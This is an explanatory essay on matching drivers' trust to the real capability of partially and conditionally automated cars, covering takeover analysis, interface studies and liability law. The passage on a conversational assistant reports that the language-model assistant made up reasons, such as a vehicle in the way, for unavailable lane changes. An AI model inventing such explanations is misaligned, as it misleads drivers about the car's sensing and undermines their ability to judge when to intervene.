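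Physiological signals such as sweating are least useful in demanding conditions, where aversion is most disputed. A driver passing roadworkers a metre from her mirror may sweat just as much when she is steering as when the car is. To isolate her reaction to the automation, researchers would have to record her on the same stretch with the system off and compare the two recordings.

### How well ratings and behaviour agree

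Trust ratings and behaviour agree better when researchers compare situations than when they compare people. Average trust, takeovers and gaze all shifted in the expected directions between the sunny and rainy drives that Ebinger and colleagues ran. But heavy rain and a drifting car could affect all three even if a driver's trust rating did not predict how her behaviour would differ from other drivers'.

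Comparisons between people provide weaker evidence. In Halama and colleagues' Tesla trial, trust had a correlation of 0.25 with handing over control, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in handing over control. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports a much closer link, with a model that included trust scores explaining over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. But people rated their trust and stated their intentions within minutes of each other, about a system they had only read about.

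Owners' reports of their own behaviour have a similar weakness. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021), trust and expected performance both predicted how much owners used the automation, but the data on trust and use came from the same questionnaire. Only 1% of the owners said they rarely watched the road, which is hard to reconcile with the newcomers to Autopilot who triggered an attention warning every three miles.

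The newer Purdue experiment tests the agreement within individuals. Jeevanandam and Jain used each driver's earlier ratings, the presence of roadworks and whether the automation was on to estimate a range for her trust, perceived risk or workload, depending on which seemed to influence her. They then checked whether her next rating was compatible with that range. For 11 drivers, at least three quarters of the later ratings were compatible with the estimated ranges.

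Some of that success was easy to achieve because the estimated range was wide. Two drivers' ratings were always compatible, but the range covered 38% of all possible answers on average for one driver and less than 1% for the other. Switching the automation on or off thus seems to be strong evidence of some drivers' state of mind and very weak evidence of others'.

### Why the level of trust isn't its calibration

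Even an exact measure of a driver's trust can't show by itself whether that trust is too low or too high. After watching a video of an automated car driving safely through a city, participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study rated their trust at 4.1 out of 7 on average. That score might be too low if the car was excellent, or far too high if it drove safely that day only by luck.

Beltrão and colleagues' study shows how easily a level of trust can be mistaken for calibration. They had people answer a trust questionnaire and then choose a phrase to describe their trust, from complete distrust to complete trust. They set the boundaries between categories roughly halfway between the average scores of people who chose neighbouring phrases, but they did not measure how well the facial recognition or payment systems worked. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a score in the top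 category, which they treat as a possible warning sign, reflects too much trust.

Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust ratings with several measures of the skin-cancer software's performance, including its accuracy (the share of predictions that were right) and its recall (the share of cancers that it caught). The ratings averaged about 70 out of 100 and came closest to the accuracy people had experienced. The choice of measure matters because someone whose trust matches the software's accuracy may trust it far more or less than its recall warrants.

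A driver may be wrong to rely on the automation even when her trust rating exactly matches its success rate. In the earlier junction example, the driver should rely on the automation only if it errs less than once in 20,000 passages. If it handled 99.9% of junctions and she rated her trust at 99.9 out of 100, she would still be wrong to rely on it, because it would err about once in 1,000 passages.

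Resolution avoids this problem of units because it concerns whether trust changes when capability does. Researchers can test it through drivers' choices, without asking for a rating.

### Two drivers with twenty takeovers each

Suppose Ana and Ben each drive through 100 sets of roadworks, and the automation would fail at five of them without intervention. Each driver takes control 20 times, before anything has gone wrong.

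| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 20 | 20 |
| Failures avoided (hits) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unnecessary takeovers (false alarms) | 16 of 95 | 19 of 95 |
| d′ | 1.8 | 0 |

Ana takes over mostly at roadworks where the car would fail, and much less often at others. Ben takes over at a fifth of the roadworks of each kind, so he does no better than if he chose at random. Yet a count of takeovers would make them look equally cautious.

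The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they respond to it. Imagine that each set of roadworks gives the driver a feeling of danger, and that she takes over when the feeling is strong enough. The strength varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The quantity d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average feeling when the car would fail and the average feeling when it wouldn't, measured in standard deviations:

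d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0. Ana's hit rate of 0.80 becomes 0.84 and her false alarm rate of 0.17 becomes −0.96, so her d′ is 1.80. Ben's two rates are both 0.20, so his d′ is 0.

Discriminating well doesn't rule out aversion. Sixteen of Ana's 20 takeovers were unnecessary, and someone might conclude that she is too quick to take the wheel. Whether she is depends on the costs. On the bell-curve model, she should take over whenever her feeling of danger is at least this many times as likely before a failure as otherwise:

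(95 / 5) × (cost of an unnecessary takeover / cost of a missed failure)

Ana's results imply that she takes over once the feeling is about 1.1 times as likely before a failure as at other times. That threshold is best if missing a failure is about 17 times as bad as taking over unnecessarily. If a missed failure could injure a roadworker and an unnecessary takeover takes only a little effort, the true figure is probably much higher than 17, and Ana ought to take over more often than she does. The figure would be lower if she could usually correct the car after it went wrong, or if taking over were risky.

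Five failures are also very few to judge a driver by. A driver choosing 20 roadworks at random would avoid four or more of the five failures only about once in 190 attempts, so Ana is almost certainly not guessing. Ben's case is less clear, because a driver who avoids half of all failures on average would still avoid at most one of these five about 19% of the time. If the automation failed at one set of roadworks in 1,000, researchers would have to follow each driver through about 5,000 sets to see five failures. They would also have to decide what counts as one passage, and Walker and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on where a "situation" begins and ends for a driver.

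### What the car would have done

Nobody could fill in Ana's column on a real road, because once she takes over, there is no way to know what the car would have done. Benk and Sokol (2026) raise this objection more generally in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that calibration presupposes an oracle that can determine whether the system was right.

The log would still contain some evidence. Ana and Ben each left the automation on 80 times, and it failed once for Ana and four times for Ben. If researchers knew from other data that the automation fails at 5% of roadworks, they could see that Ben's record is what chance would produce and Ana's looks better. But a driver who couldn't tell where the automation was likely to fail would still see at most one failure in 80 about 9% of the time. Researchers would also need a source for the 5% figure, and other drivers' records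 have the same gaps.

Manufacturers could try to reconstruct the missing outcomes by replaying each takeover in simulation. They would load the recorded scene, start the same version of the software just before the driver intervened, and let it continue driving.

A replay is most convincing over a second or two, as when the car is already heading for a cone. After that, the simulated car has left the real car's path, so the software has to generate what its cameras would have seen and estimate how the lorry alongside or a worker stepping back would have reacted. The takeovers at the centre of the dispute are the hardest to replay, because a cautious driver takes over at the sign, nearly half a minute before the cones. The replay also leaves out the driver, who would still have been supervising the automation if she had left it on and might have corrected the error herself. Outside researchers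 can't easily check the results, since they need the manufacturer's software and recordings.

In simulator experiments, researchers script the automation's failures in advance, so when a driver takes over, they know whether it would have failed. They could also ask drivers to press a button whenever they would take over, let the car continue, and see how it copes. Drivers might press the button more readily than they would take the wheel, but researchers would know whether each takeover would have been necessary.

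### Flawless automation and what drivers could know

Knowing whether a driver should have relied on the automation doesn't always settle whether the driver is averse. In the Purdue experiments, the automation never erred, but the participants didn't know that. If calibration means matching trust to the automation's true reliability, every takeover was a mistake. Researchers couldn't calculate d′ because there were no failures to detect.

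Walker and colleagues seem to apply this standard when they describe distrust of a vehicle that drives safely and legally as poor calibration. If calibration instead means matching trust to the evidence a driver has, the same takeovers look defensible, because a few error-free passages rule out only very high error rates.

The choice between these standards affects how we judge drivers' caution in the newer Purdue experiment, where two of the 20 participants crashed into a vehicle or an object on the road. The automation could complete the route without error, so they presumably crashed while steering themselves. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that driving by hand was more dangerous in that simulator. Drivers' caution can fairly be criticized for making them less safe, though it can also fairly be defended because they had no way of knowing that.

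Researchers could test the second standard by asking for predictions instead of ratings, such as how many of the next 100 roadworks the car would mishandle. Suppose a driver begins by expecting ten, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had seen the car fail at one of ten roadworks. If the car then handles ten roadworks without failing, she should expect about five, and after 40 about two. If she still says ten, she is either ignoring the evidence or assuming that the next roadworks will be different. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that people's ratings became better calibrated over 15 cases, though 15 may be too few for much learning.

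Slow learning might reflect ordinary stubbornness rather than aversion to machines. To test whether drivers judge machines more harshly than people, researchers would need to show a second group the same 40 passages and tell them that a human chauffeur was driving. Neither Jian's questionnaire nor Körber's includes such a comparison. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, viewers' trust in a car that seemed to ignore a pedestrian averaged 2.06 out of 7, but they might have rated a human driver who did the same just as low.

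### Doubts about calibration as a goal

Some researchers now question whether calibrated trust is the right goal. Feng is concerned with cars that talk to their drivers. If the same voice recommends a route, explains a hazard and asks the driver to look ahead, a general trust rating may mix the driver's opinions of all three. The car's prompts also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. A driver who looks at a blocked lane because the car told her to may have understood less than one who looked unprompted, but an eye tracker records the same glance for both.

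Feng regards drivers' later choices about a particular function as stronger evidence than favourable ratings. But she doesn't conclude that researchers should abandon their models of trust, some of which may only need refitting to data from such cars.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration works for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people know the possible situations and outcomes, but works badly for large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or keep changing. In their example, a hiker follows software that correctly identifies the shorter path, and is then injured in a storm because the path has no shelter. The advice deserved her trust, but knowing that is little help in judging whether she made a good decision.

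A driver at roadworks is closer to the small world, because she has two main options, the bad outcomes are fairly clear, and she mainly lacks the probabilities. Benk and Sokol call this ambiguity, and they accept that more information can reduce it. Their objection is therefore weaker for cars than for, say, medical or legal advice, although a software update can change the probabilities overnight.

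They also point out that trusting a system is only one of several ways to manage uncertainty. Another is to adopt a rule in advance. A driver who always steers through roadworks herself doesn't have to assess each set of cones at 100 km/h. Judged by a log of her takeovers, her trust would seem to have poor resolution, because she takes over at harmless cones as readily as at confusing ones. But telling them apart takes attention, so the rule may be worthwhile even though it leads to unnecessary takeovers.

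Benk and Sokol discuss the reply that calibration just needs better mathematics, which would state how likely and how bad each outcome is, as in Ana's case. They argue that this works only once somebody has settled what the problem is. They also discuss a stricter position from Hullman and colleagues (2025), that researchers who don't specify what people stand to gain or lose can describe their behaviour but can't rigorously call it wrong. Benk and Sokol think this would exclude the most interesting decisions. For driving, the requirement seems reasonable, because researchers can at least estimate how bad a missed failure and an unnecessary takeover would be. Without those estimates, they can report how often drivers took over but not whether that was too often.

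## Designing vehicles so that trust matches capability

A design measure improves calibration only if it helps the driver tell situations the car can handle from those it can't. Ben, in the earlier example, took over at a fifth of all roadworks, whether or not the car would have failed there. A stern warning in the manual might make him take over at two fifths of them. He would then avoid about twice as many failures and make about twice as many unnecessary takeovers, but his d′ would still be zero because he would be no better at recognising the dangerous roadworks. The warning could still be worthwhile if avoiding those failures matters more than the extra unnecessary takeovers.

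Few experiments on vehicle design count correct and incorrect takeovers separately. Most report how much drivers trusted or liked the design, or how fast they reacted, and a design can do well on all of these by raising trust in all conditions.

### Names and introductions

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested how the name and description of a Level 2 system affect drivers. They had 90 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland motorway, with the logos covered. Half received materials that called the system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, while the rest received materials that called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the same basic safety information.

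All but two participants understood that they had to watch the road and be ready to act. But the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the car than the DriveAssist group, including in situations it couldn't handle, such as slowing down for a tollbooth. Even after the drive, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system didn't respond to vehicles alongside, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group also had their hands away from the wheel 88% of the time and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 77% and 54% for the DriveAssist group.

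Drivers who took their hands off the wheel weren't misusing the automation, because Super Cruise allows it. Both groups also used the automation for 92–93% of the drive, but the researchers had asked them to use it as much as they were comfortable with. The experiment therefore measured whether people's beliefs about the system were accurate, but not whether they relied on it appropriately. It also can't separate the effect of the system's name from that of the brochure's emphasis, because the two always appeared together. Still, a law against misleading names wouldn't change what the brochure emphasizes.

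After an easy motorway drive, the two groups' beliefs about avoiding collisions were closer together, mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The drive also made both groups more confident that the car could get through a work zone with shifted lanes, which was beyond its capabilities.

Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read a description of adaptive cruise control that was accurate, left out the system's problems, or invented extra ones. Over three drives in six weeks, their beliefs moved towards the truth. Trust fell among those who hadn't been told about the problems, and ended lower than in either of the other groups. Presumably experience corrects a belief only when the driver meets a situation that tests it.

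How drivers are introduced to a system can also affect safety. In a German simulator study that Singer and Jenness describe, people read material written to raise or lower their trust in a conditionally automated (Level 3) car. The high-trust group looked away from the road more and responded more slowly when they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle. Six of the 40 participants hit it, all of them in the high-trust group. Lowering trust evidently helped in that emergency, but it might also have led to needless takeovers in other situations.

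### A manual and a tutor

Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) tested whether written information helps people judge when to take over from a partially automated car. In *Should I take over?*, they gave half of 28 people a description of the car's functions and limits, and the other half nothing. Everyone then watched videos of city driving in a simulator and pressed a button whenever they would have taken over. The researchers had decided beforehand which situations required a takeover. The written information did not appear to help people decide correctly.

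The same group then tried teaching people while they drove. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) compared a brochure with a tutor that spoke to the driver and projected pictures onto the windscreen. The tutor introduced each function on an empty road, mentioned the relevant limits as a difficult situation approached, and commented afterwards on what the driver had done. It never told drivers whether to take over. Nineteen people used the tutor and 19 read the brochure. Both groups drove two sessions on one day, with the tutor active only in the first, and 11 people from each group returned two weeks later.

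This experiment comes closest to the test a design measure should pass, because the car couldn't cope in half of the situations and the researchers counted both kinds of error. The table shows approximate rates derived from their counts, and d′ calculated from those rates.

| Session and group | Left on when the car would fail | Off when the car would cope | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, brochure | 28% | 40% | 0.8 |
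| First, tutor | 14% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Second, brochure | 21% | 21% | 1.6 |
| Second, tutor | 16% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Two weeks later, brochure | 14% | 16% | 2.1 |
| Two weeks later, tutor | 5% | 34% | 2.1 |

While the tutor was active, drivers were better at telling the situations apart. Two weeks later, both groups told them apart equally well, but the people who had used the tutor were quicker to take control. This is a change in caution rather than calibration, though it may still be worthwhile if a missed failure is much worse than a needless takeover. The later figures are rough because so few people returned.

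The tutor made little difference at roadworks, where only two people in each group wrongly left the automation on. But where a bus hid a pedestrian from the car's cameras, twelve people with the brochure left it on, compared with three with the tutor. So people seem to need more help with hazards that look ordinary but that the sensors can't detect than with hazards that look dangerous.

Some mistakes came from reasonable inferences. At a junction with priority signs, many drivers switched off a system that would have handled it, and several explained that nearby buildings might block its cameras. They had earlier encountered a junction where houses did block them. A tutor can teach drivers that buildings can block the cameras, but drivers also need to know what their car's cameras can detect from its current position.

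### Showing what the car has detected

A screen that shows what the car has detected could supply that information. If it shows the lorry and the cones but not the road worker, the driver has good reason to take over. But to notice that something is missing, she has to compare the screen with the road, just when she most needs to look at the road. At the junction with the cyclist, she had only 0.9 seconds to react.

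A display of the car's uncertainty would be less demanding for her. Suppose the car would fail at five of 100 roadworks and shows an amber light when its perception is uncertain. If the light comes on at four of those five and at ten of the other 95, the chance of failure is 29% when the light is on and about 1% when it is off. If Ben took over whenever he saw amber, he would take over 14 times instead of 20 and avoid four failures instead of one.

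An uncertainty display helps only with failures the car can anticipate. Suppose the light detects only one of the five failures, with the same ten false alarms. When the light is off, the chance of failure is 4.5%, barely below the 5% without a light. A driver who relaxes because the light is off is less safe than she would be without the display. NHTSA suspects a similar problem with Tesla's warnings in fog and glare.

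Displays and announcements seem to raise trust. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) reports that information about the automation increased drivers' trust and acceptance in simulator experiments with partial and conditional automation. Announcing the car's manoeuvres by sound was particularly effective. Raising trust is useful if drivers trusted the car too little beforehand, but higher trust is not evidence that they relied on it in the right situations.

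Information can also make unreliable automation more dangerous. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, cite a study of people identifying targets with an automated assistant. More information about how the assistant worked led to the best performance when it was reliable and the worst when it wasn't, which suggests that the information had made people complacent. They also note that telling people about a system's uncertainty may lower their trust. Designers should want that effect when the system is in fact uncertain.

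### Explaining a takeover request

Taylor and colleagues tested what a car should say when it asks for help. Thirty people drove a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot as its voice. In one drive the robot said what was happening and why, and in the other it gave the reason only if the driver asked. Half of the participants heard only true information. For the other half, one in three pieces of information about an event was false.

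Drivers found the robot that waited for questions more natural. Those with accurate robots also took over faster and complied with more requests when the robot waited to be asked. Taylor and colleagues treat compliance as a sign of trust, but it reveals little about whether drivers could tell when trust was warranted, because they refused only nine of 240 requests and the car avoided the obstacle even when they refused. Everyone also met the more talkative robot before the one that waited, so practice may explain some of the difference between the two.

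The timing and placement of a takeover warning matter as well as its content. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies, one with 37 people on how much warning to give (4, 8 or 12 seconds) and one with 29 on where to display it. It recommends a long warning on the windscreen for harmless events in complex surroundings, and a shorter one on the central console for hazards in simple surroundings. These rules apply only once the car has detected that it needs help, so they don't help a Level 2 driver whose car follows an old white line without detecting a fault.

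### Conversational assistants

Cars that hold a conversation could let drivers question a decision without taking over. Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, tested an assistant built on a large language model. A driver could tell it to change lane or warn it of an obstacle, and it could propose a manoeuvre and explain why. Separate software checked each request for safety and kept control of the car. The 28 participants each drove one simulated route with the assistant and another with ordinary takeover requests.

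When the assistant proposed a manoeuvre, the driver had three to five seconds to accept or refuse before the car decided automatically. Drivers let the time run out on 71% of lane changes and 58% of merges. Their silence might have meant that they agreed, or that they weren't following what was happening. When drivers responded to a proposed lane change, half of the responses took 0.28 seconds or less. That is hardly enough time to check a mirror, though they may have decided while the assistant was speaking.

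The evidence does not fully support Vasquez and colleagues' conclusion that the assistant improved trust and safety without causing over-reliance. Participants rated the assistant higher on all four questions about trust and understanding, but the difference was significant only for predictability (4.93 against 4.11), and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for testing four questions. In town, drivers left their lane a quarter as often with the assistant. They also drove by hand less often with it, so part of the improvement may be due to more automated driving.

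The experiment did not measure whether people relied on the car in the right places. Drivers made at least one kind of needless takeover, taking control at a traffic light that was already turning green for them. Signs of physical arousal stayed higher with the assistant. Vasquez and colleagues interpret this as engagement, but stress could produce the same signs.

Conversation also adds a new source of error. The assistant misstated or added something in 17 of its 214 spoken messages, about 8% (the paper gives 8.7%). Sometimes the car reported only that a lane change was unavailable, and the assistant made up a reason, such as a vehicle in the way. A driver who checks her mirror and sees no vehicle might conclude that the car's sensors are faulty, while one who doesn't check gains confidence from an invented explanation. Spoken explanations are also too slow to help in an emergency, because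 the software took about 1.5 seconds on average to process what a driver said, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time.

### Adapting to the driver

Extra information can help some drivers and overwhelm others. Vasquez and colleagues cite work by Morra and colleagues in which a display of what the car perceived and planned made the ride less stressful but increased mental load. In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) proposed that the car adjust how much it shows according to the driver's trust and workload. They modelled a driver in a hands-off Level 2 car who decides at each city junction whether to rely on the automation.

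The car can't observe trust, so it estimates the probability that the driver has high trust. In an invented example, this estimate starts at 50%. Drivers with high trust leave the automation on at a busy junction 90% of the time, and drivers with low trust 45% of the time. When the driver leaves it on at the junction, the estimate rises to 67%. The car estimates her workload in a similar way, partly from where she is looking.

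It then chooses how much to show at the next junction. Suppose the automation is unreliable there, so the car should encourage her to take over. With a plain display there is a 25% chance that she will. A detailed one would raise that to 55% if her workload is low, but reduce it to 15% if she is already overloaded and can't take it in. If *w* is the probability that she is overloaded, the detailed display is better when

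0.30 × (1 − *w*) > 0.10 × *w*,

which is true as long as *w* is below 75%.

Finally, the car updates its estimates from her response. If it shows the plain display and she takes over, the probability that her trust is high falls from 67% to about 27%. If it shows the detailed display, it should lower its estimate by less, because the display may have prompted the takeover. It repeats this process at the next junction. Where the automation is reliable, the car would choose whichever display makes her more likely to leave the automation on.

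Akash and colleagues showed that their model could vary the display in this way. Later work has mostly tried to improve the estimates. The Purdue models described earlier are one attempt, but their success has been uneven and they have so far been tested only in simulators. Ayoub and colleagues, cited by Vasquez and colleagues, predicted changes in trust from eye movements and physiological signals. The method also has a second requirement, which is harder to meet than a good estimate of trust.

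Adaptive calibration also requires an accurate estimate of how reliable the car will be at the next junction. If the estimate doesn't include the risk that the car will fail to detect a cyclist, the car will choose the display that encourages the driver to leave the automation on. If the estimate shows that the car will probably fail, the car could slow down or ask the driver to take over. Adaptive calibration is therefore most useful when the manufacturer knows from fleet data that a type of junction is difficult, but the car can't predict on which crossings it will fail.

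### Limiting use and watching the driver

A carmaker can avoid some of these problems by preventing drivers from using the automation where it performs badly. Super Cruise works only on roads that General Motors has mapped, so a driver can't leave it on at a city junction full of cyclists. The engineers decide where she can use it, with far more evidence than she could collect.

Limiting where a system can operate means that drivers must take over at the boundary. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, the car reached the end of its mapped road and returned control without advance warning. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to grasp the wheel, and the slowest took 12 seconds. People trained through an on-road demonstration rated their training as more useful than those who had watched a video, but they were the least likely to respond promptly. A maker who relied on these ratings would have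 chosen the demonstration. Since the end of the map is known in advance, the car could at least warn the driver a minute before reaching it.

A map also can't show fog or cones put out that morning, so the driver still has to judge those herself. Limiting where the system works may lead drivers to trust it too much inside the permitted area. More Super Cruise users than Autopilot users told IIHS that they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although the difference could have other causes.

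Driver monitoring deals with attention more than trust. Super Cruise uses a camera to detect from the driver's head and eyes whether she is watching the road. In the version that Singer and Jenness used, a driver who ignored the early alert saw a red light on the steering wheel and had to take control. If she did nothing for about ten seconds, a voice told her to take control, and the system stayed off for the rest of the trip. If she still did nothing, the car stopped and called for help. Older systems that check for a hand on the wheel can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone.

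A camera can't show whether a driver is thinking about the road, or whether she would act if the car headed for a traffic cone. Monitoring makes her more likely to notice a roadworks sign, which she must do before she can judge the danger, but it doesn't teach her which roadworks are dangerous. New Autopilot users learned to respond faster to reminders, which suggests that monitoring can change habits, though perhaps only enough to satisfy the monitoring system.

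Frequent warnings may also lead drivers to ignore them. Suppose a camera catches 90% of inattentive moments and wrongly flags 2% of attentive ones. About 92% of warnings are then justified for a driver who is inattentive 20% of the time, but only about 31% for one who is inattentive 1% of the time. More attentive drivers therefore have more reason to dismiss the warnings, because a larger share of them are false. A maker can reduce this problem by delaying the first alert, but distracted drivers then go longer without a warning.

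### Steering together

A driver may take over near a cyclist because she feels responsible, as some owners did, or wants to leave more room, even if she doesn't expect a crash. Telling her that the car detects 99.9% of cyclists doesn't address either reason. If turning the wheel switches the automation off, she must either accept the gap the car leaves or do all the driving herself.

Shared steering would let her widen the gap and keep the automation on. In a simple version, the steering wheel behaves like a spring centred on the car's chosen path:

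gap = the car's own gap + (the driver's turning force / stiffness of the wheel)

If the car would pass one metre from a cyclist, and its path shifts by one metre for every 4 newton metres of torque on the wheel, the driver can widen the gap to 1.5 metres with a light pull of 2 newton metres. When she stops pulling, the car returns to its own path.

A small correction that leaves the automation on is like the adjustments that made people accept an imperfect model in the forecasting experiments. The driver may be no better at predicting where the car would fail, but a wrong prediction does less harm because she can be cautious without giving up the automation's help.

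The evidence for sharing control between driver and car is promising but limited. In George and colleagues' experiment, drivers reacted sooner when the car swerved at a motorcyclist if they were sharing the steering. *Assisted partial take-over in conditionally automated driving*, a simulator study with 44 participants, found that assisting drivers during a takeover improved its quality. Making the takeover partial did not make it significantly more effective, although drivers began braking sooner. Neither experiment tested whether people who avoid automation near cyclists would use it if they could share the steering.

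Sharing control also has dangers. A stiff wheel makes it hard for the driver to correct a serious error, while a soft one lets a careless driver pull the car off course. The driver also has to know which automated functions stay on after she intervenes. Kim found mode confusion in an on-road study of a car with several levels of automation, and people in an online survey had no common understanding of what the driver and the car would each be doing after the driver stepped in. A driver who steers away from a cyclist and wrongly believes that the car is still controlling its speed could be in more danger than if she had switched off all the automation.

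### Which results a carmaker has reason to prefer

A carmaker has commercial reasons to favour designs that raise trust in all conditions. Drivers who leave the automation on are more likely to keep paying for it, and their miles add to the total the company can advertise. After customer testing, the company may therefore keep a confident-sounding assistant or a display full of correctly detected cars, even if it leads people to rely on the automation at roadworks it can't handle. It may also drop a tutor that makes drivers more cautious, even if the tutor prevents crashes.

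Before release, the company could test for this by having two groups drive the same test track or simulator, one with the new display and one without. Both groups would face some situations that the automation handles and others in which it would fail. If drivers with the display take over less often in both kinds of situation, it has only made them more trusting. To pass, the display should reduce either needless takeovers or missed failures without increasing the other. The company should also repeat the test some weeks later, because the tutor's advantage in discrimination had disappeared after two weeks.

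## How law and regulation shape reliance

Drivers can have legal as well as safety reasons for caution. The law determines who is responsible for a crash, so drivers of two cars that crash equally often can face very different legal consequences. The law also limits where manufacturers may offer automation and what they may call it, which affects how much drivers trust it.

Liability can be added to the decision rule as a cost of crashing. Let *c_a* be the driver's chance of a crash with the automation on, including errors she fails to correct, and *c_h* her chance of a crash when steering by hand. A crash costs her *H* in injury to herself. If she was steering, it also costs her *L* in legal consequences, such as prosecution, a driving ban or a claim for damages. If the automation was on, she bears a fraction *f* of that legal cost. Considering only her own interests, she should rely on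 the automation when

*c_a* × (*H* + *f* × *L*) < *c_h* × (*H* + *L*).

Suppose *H* and *L* are equal. If she is fully liable for the automation's crashes, *f* is 1 and she should rely on it whenever it is safer than she is. If she has complete immunity, *f* is 0 and she benefits from relying on it as long as it crashes less than twice as often as she does. If courts punished her more harshly for having let a machine steer, so that *f* was 1.5, she would benefit from relying on it only if it crashed at least 20% less often than she does.

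In that last case, she would be sensible to reject a car slightly safer than herself, even though the road workers would be better off if she used it. With immunity, she might rely on a car that puts the workers in more danger than her own driving would. Lawmakers therefore have to make sure that a car drives well before they grant its driver immunity.

### Who answers for a crash

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines immunity for drivers with a safety check. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. The Act requires these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that needs a supervising driver can't qualify, however well it drives, so the Act doesn't change the legal position of drivers using partial automation (Level 2).

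In a car authorised for conditional automation (Level 3), the person at the controls becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system drives. She can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She must still be fit to drive and meet other duties, such as having insurance. If she needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand, which gives her a set period to do so. Her immunity ends when that period does, even if she hasn't responded, though the car must be able to handle her failure to respond safely. The government aims to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

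The United States has no national equivalent, and state laws differ. Florida's traffic law treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged, but the rule applies only to systems that do all the driving.

| | Great Britain under the 2024 Act | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | The driver answers for the driving | The driver answers for the driving, but a jury can assign part of the fault to the maker |
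| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The user-in-charge is immune until the transition period ends | The system counts as the operator while engaged |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | Occupants are passengers, and a licensed operator oversees the trip | The system counts as the operator, with or without a person in the car |

Compensation for victims is separate from prosecution. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victim of a crash that a self-driving car caused, so an injured road worker doesn't have to prove a software fault before being paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

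These differences change the legal consequences of taking over. A Level 2 driver is responsible for the car whether she steers past the cones or supervises the automation, so she loses no legal protection by switching it off. A user-in-charge who takes over at the same cones loses her immunity. If the car then hits a worker, she may face prosecution that she would have avoided by leaving the automation on. British law will therefore discourage unprompted takeovers in authorised cars, which is desirable only if those cars drive as well as the Act requires.

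### The Florida verdict

A crash near Key Largo in April 2019 led to the best-known American court case on how a driver and a manufacturer share responsibility at Level 2. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

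On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash by pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. McGee said he had trusted the technology too much.

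Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

The jury still gave the driver two thirds of the fault, in line with the experiment by Beckers and colleagues in which people mainly blamed the driver. If a driver expected a court to divide the cost this way, *f* would be 0.67 in the earlier example, and she would have reason to rely on automation that crashed up to 20% more often than she did. In practice the verdict should change her behaviour less than that, because it divided only money, much of which insurers pay in ordinary cases. She would still bear any driving ban or prison sentence alone. The verdict probably matters more to makers, who now know that a warning to stay attentive may not protect them if their design or advertising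 encourages drivers to ignore it.

### What the rules for supervised systems require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets out the main international rules for partial automation in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Many countries recognise UNECE vehicle approvals, though the United States doesn't. Its introduction expresses the same concern as Bainbridge, that people supervise a system less as it gets better. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to prevent foreseeable misuse and keep the driver engaged.

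Most of this depends on monitoring the driver's hands and eyes. In the original text, the car must signal for hands on the wheel within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if it detects that she is watching the road. If she looks away, the warnings must escalate on a fixed schedule.

| Longest time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
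| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 500 m |

A driver who looks down as she passes the roadworks sign, 800 metres before the cones, would get every warning in time. If she looks down 100 metres before the cones, she reaches them in 3.6 seconds, before the car has to warn her. A brief glance can also satisfy the monitor, since looking at the road can count as renewed attention after only 0.2 seconds, although the manufacturer must have some way of dealing with repeated glances away. UNECE concedes that the monitoring can't directly detect whether a driver's mind is wandering.

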